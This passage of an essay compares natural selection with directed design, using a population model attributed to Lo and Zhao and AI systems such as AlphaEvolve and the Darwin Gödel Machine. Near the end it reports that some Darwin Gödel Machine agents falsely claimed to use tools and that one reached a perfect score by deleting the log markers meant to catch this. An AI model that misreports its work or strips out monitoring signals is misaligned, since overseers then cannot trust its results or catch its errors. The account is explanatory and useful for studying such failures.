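Each individual in their model chooses between two actions, and the environment decides which of them succeeds. Action *a* succeeds with probability p and action *b* otherwise. Those who chose correctly leave m offspring each, and the rest leave none. If a fraction f of a lineage chooses *a*, its long-run growth rate is

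log m + p log f + (1 − p) log(1 − f)

This has a single maximum at f = p. A lineage that always chose *a* would die out the first time *b* succeeded, so a lineage does best by dividing its members between the actions in proportion to how often each succeeds.

Lo and Zhao then change the environment by raising p from 0.4 to 0.6. One individual in 10,000 already has the new best behaviour. The rest still choose *a* 40% of the time, and their lineage grows about 8% more slowly per generation than the best possible. With selection alone, the population adapts only as the rare lineage spreads. With inherited learning, the others also close 10% of their remaining gap to the best behaviour in each generation. With directed search, they first try one or more variants of their behaviour, each closing a random share of the gap, up to half. They keep the best variant and then learn as before. The table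 shows how many generations each method takes to reduce the lost growth to a given share of its initial level.

| Remaining loss | Selection alone | Inherited learning | Directed search, one variant | Directed search, ten variants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 125 | 11 | 3.4 | 2.0 |
| 1% | 145 | 22 | 6.2 | 3.9 |
| 0.1% | 160 | 33 | 9.0 | 5.2 |

Directed search with a single variant reaches the 1% level more than 20 times as fast as selection, even though the landscape has no valleys. The rarity of the right behaviour accounts for roughly 114 of selection's 145 generations, according to Lo and Zhao's formula for very rare lineages. Each additional variant helps less than the last, as with blind jumps, because no variant can close more than half of the gap.

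The long-run ranking holds in this example only if learning closes at least 7.8% of the gap per generation. If learning closed only 5%, the final approach to the optimum would be slower than with selection alone, because slow learning makes the two lineages more alike and so removes the difference that selection acts on. The population would still reach the 1% level much sooner, in about 45 generations, because it would not have to wait for the rare lineage to spread.

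Lo and Zhao simplify in ways that favour directed search. They leave out mutation, which would give selection new behaviour to work on. They also build in foresight by assuming that every variant moves towards the optimum and only the size of the move is uncertain. This assumption is reasonable on a single smooth peak, where local improvements lead to the optimum, but it would be much harder to defend on a rugged landscape. If anything, the model suggests that smoothness can help design.

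### When the designer has the wrong target

In Lo and Zhao's other main result, the evaluator that picks the best variant has the wrong target. Suppose the best behaviour is to choose *a* 60% of the time but the evaluator rewards 70%. The searching lineage moves to 70% as fast as it would have moved to 60%, and faster still with more variants. Its measured performance improves all the way, but its actual growth stays about 2% per generation below the best possible.

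Selection can correct the mistake, because survival depends on what happens and not on the evaluator's opinion. If some individuals still have the right behaviour, they gradually become more common. But their advantage is only about 2% per generation, and the correction runs at little more than a quarter of the speed of selection after the original change. The closer the wrong target is to the right one, the less harm it does and the longer it survives.

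A designer who can predict well which changes will succeed can beat selection on a smooth or rugged landscape, but only selection on real outcomes will show when those predictions are wrong. The argument from ruggedness does not account for this role of selection. In AI, selection does this only to the extent that real outcomes affect which models people keep, and the success of an open model's descendants can have little to do with what they do.

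### Programs that a language model proposes and a test selects

Some recent systems combine design and selection. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, introduced in May 2025, keeps a population of computer programs. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes how a language model rewrites parts of some of the better programs and an evaluator, usually written by the user, scores the results. The language model was trained on a great deal of code, so its changes are far from random, but they need not all be improvements because the system tests every one.

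*Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes the procedure. A person supplies instructions, a first program and the evaluator. The system picks programs from its database, prompts the language model to modify them, and runs the new code. It adds only correct programs with high scores to the database. To keep the population varied, the system can divide it into "islands" that evolve partly separately, which is close to what Wright proposed for crossing valleys. It can also keep the best program of each type, such as the best short program and the best long one, so that a program with an unusual structure survives even without the highest overall score.

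AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The previous best general method, which applies an algorithm from 1969 twice, needs 49. Others have since built similar systems, and *CodeEvolve* (2025) reports that one of them matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine problems. These results show that improvements can accumulate when a language model supplies the variation. They are weaker evidence about whether the landscape would be smooth under random edits to code, most of which would stop a program from running.

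People also do a good deal of work before the search begins. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes how experts who used AlphaEvolve for mathematics spent many months discovering the constraints and scoring that would guide it to valid solutions. A score that gives credit for partial progress can turn an isolated peak into a slope. Much of the human design in these projects went into shaping the landscape that AlphaEvolve searched.

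The Darwin Gödel Machine applies the same idea to AI agents. It is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that would rewrite its own code only after proving that the change was an improvement. That would be design by foresight alone, and nobody found a practical way to build it. The Darwin Gödel Machine instead makes a change and tests it, as *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) notes in its history of such systems. Testing doesn't give the certainty of a proof, but it made the system practical to build.

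*Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) starts with one coding agent. In each round, the system picks parents from an archive, and each parent edits its own code to produce a new agent. The system tests the new agents on programming tasks and adds those that still work to the archive, even if they score lower than their parents. A line of descent can therefore get worse and later recover, which could not happen if the system kept only the best agent. Over 80 rounds, the best agent's score rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot. Versions without the archive, or without agents that improved their own ability to make changes, did worse.

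The language model's knowledge seems to have helped by producing changes worth testing, and the archive by keeping enough variety to build on. But the agents changed only the code around the language model and left its weights the same. The gains came from better tools and ways of working, so they are evidence about a landscape of agent designs rather than about weight space.

In one case, the system also selected for the wrong target. Some agents falsely reported using software tools, and the developers detected this with markers in the agents' logs. Lo and Zhao recount that one descendant got a perfect score by removing the markers. Selection could not correct this error because the test that gave the perfect score also decided which agents survived.

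Such systems still need selection because their foresight is limited. Even if we took Spiro's 13% as the share of engineers' changes that help, an engineer would need about eight attempts for each improvement, and someone would have to find out which attempt had worked. With perfect foresight, one attempt would be enough and a population would be unnecessary.

Later systems use more foresight in choosing parents. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which judges an agent by how productive its descendants are as a group. An agent's own score can be a poor guide to this, since a mediocre agent may be one change away from a very good one. In the original Darwin Gödel Machine, people set the rules for choosing parents and maintaining the archive, and the agents could not change them. Systems called Hyperagents let agents edit the procedure they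 use to modify themselves, so the variation operator can change, and so can which designs count as neighbours.
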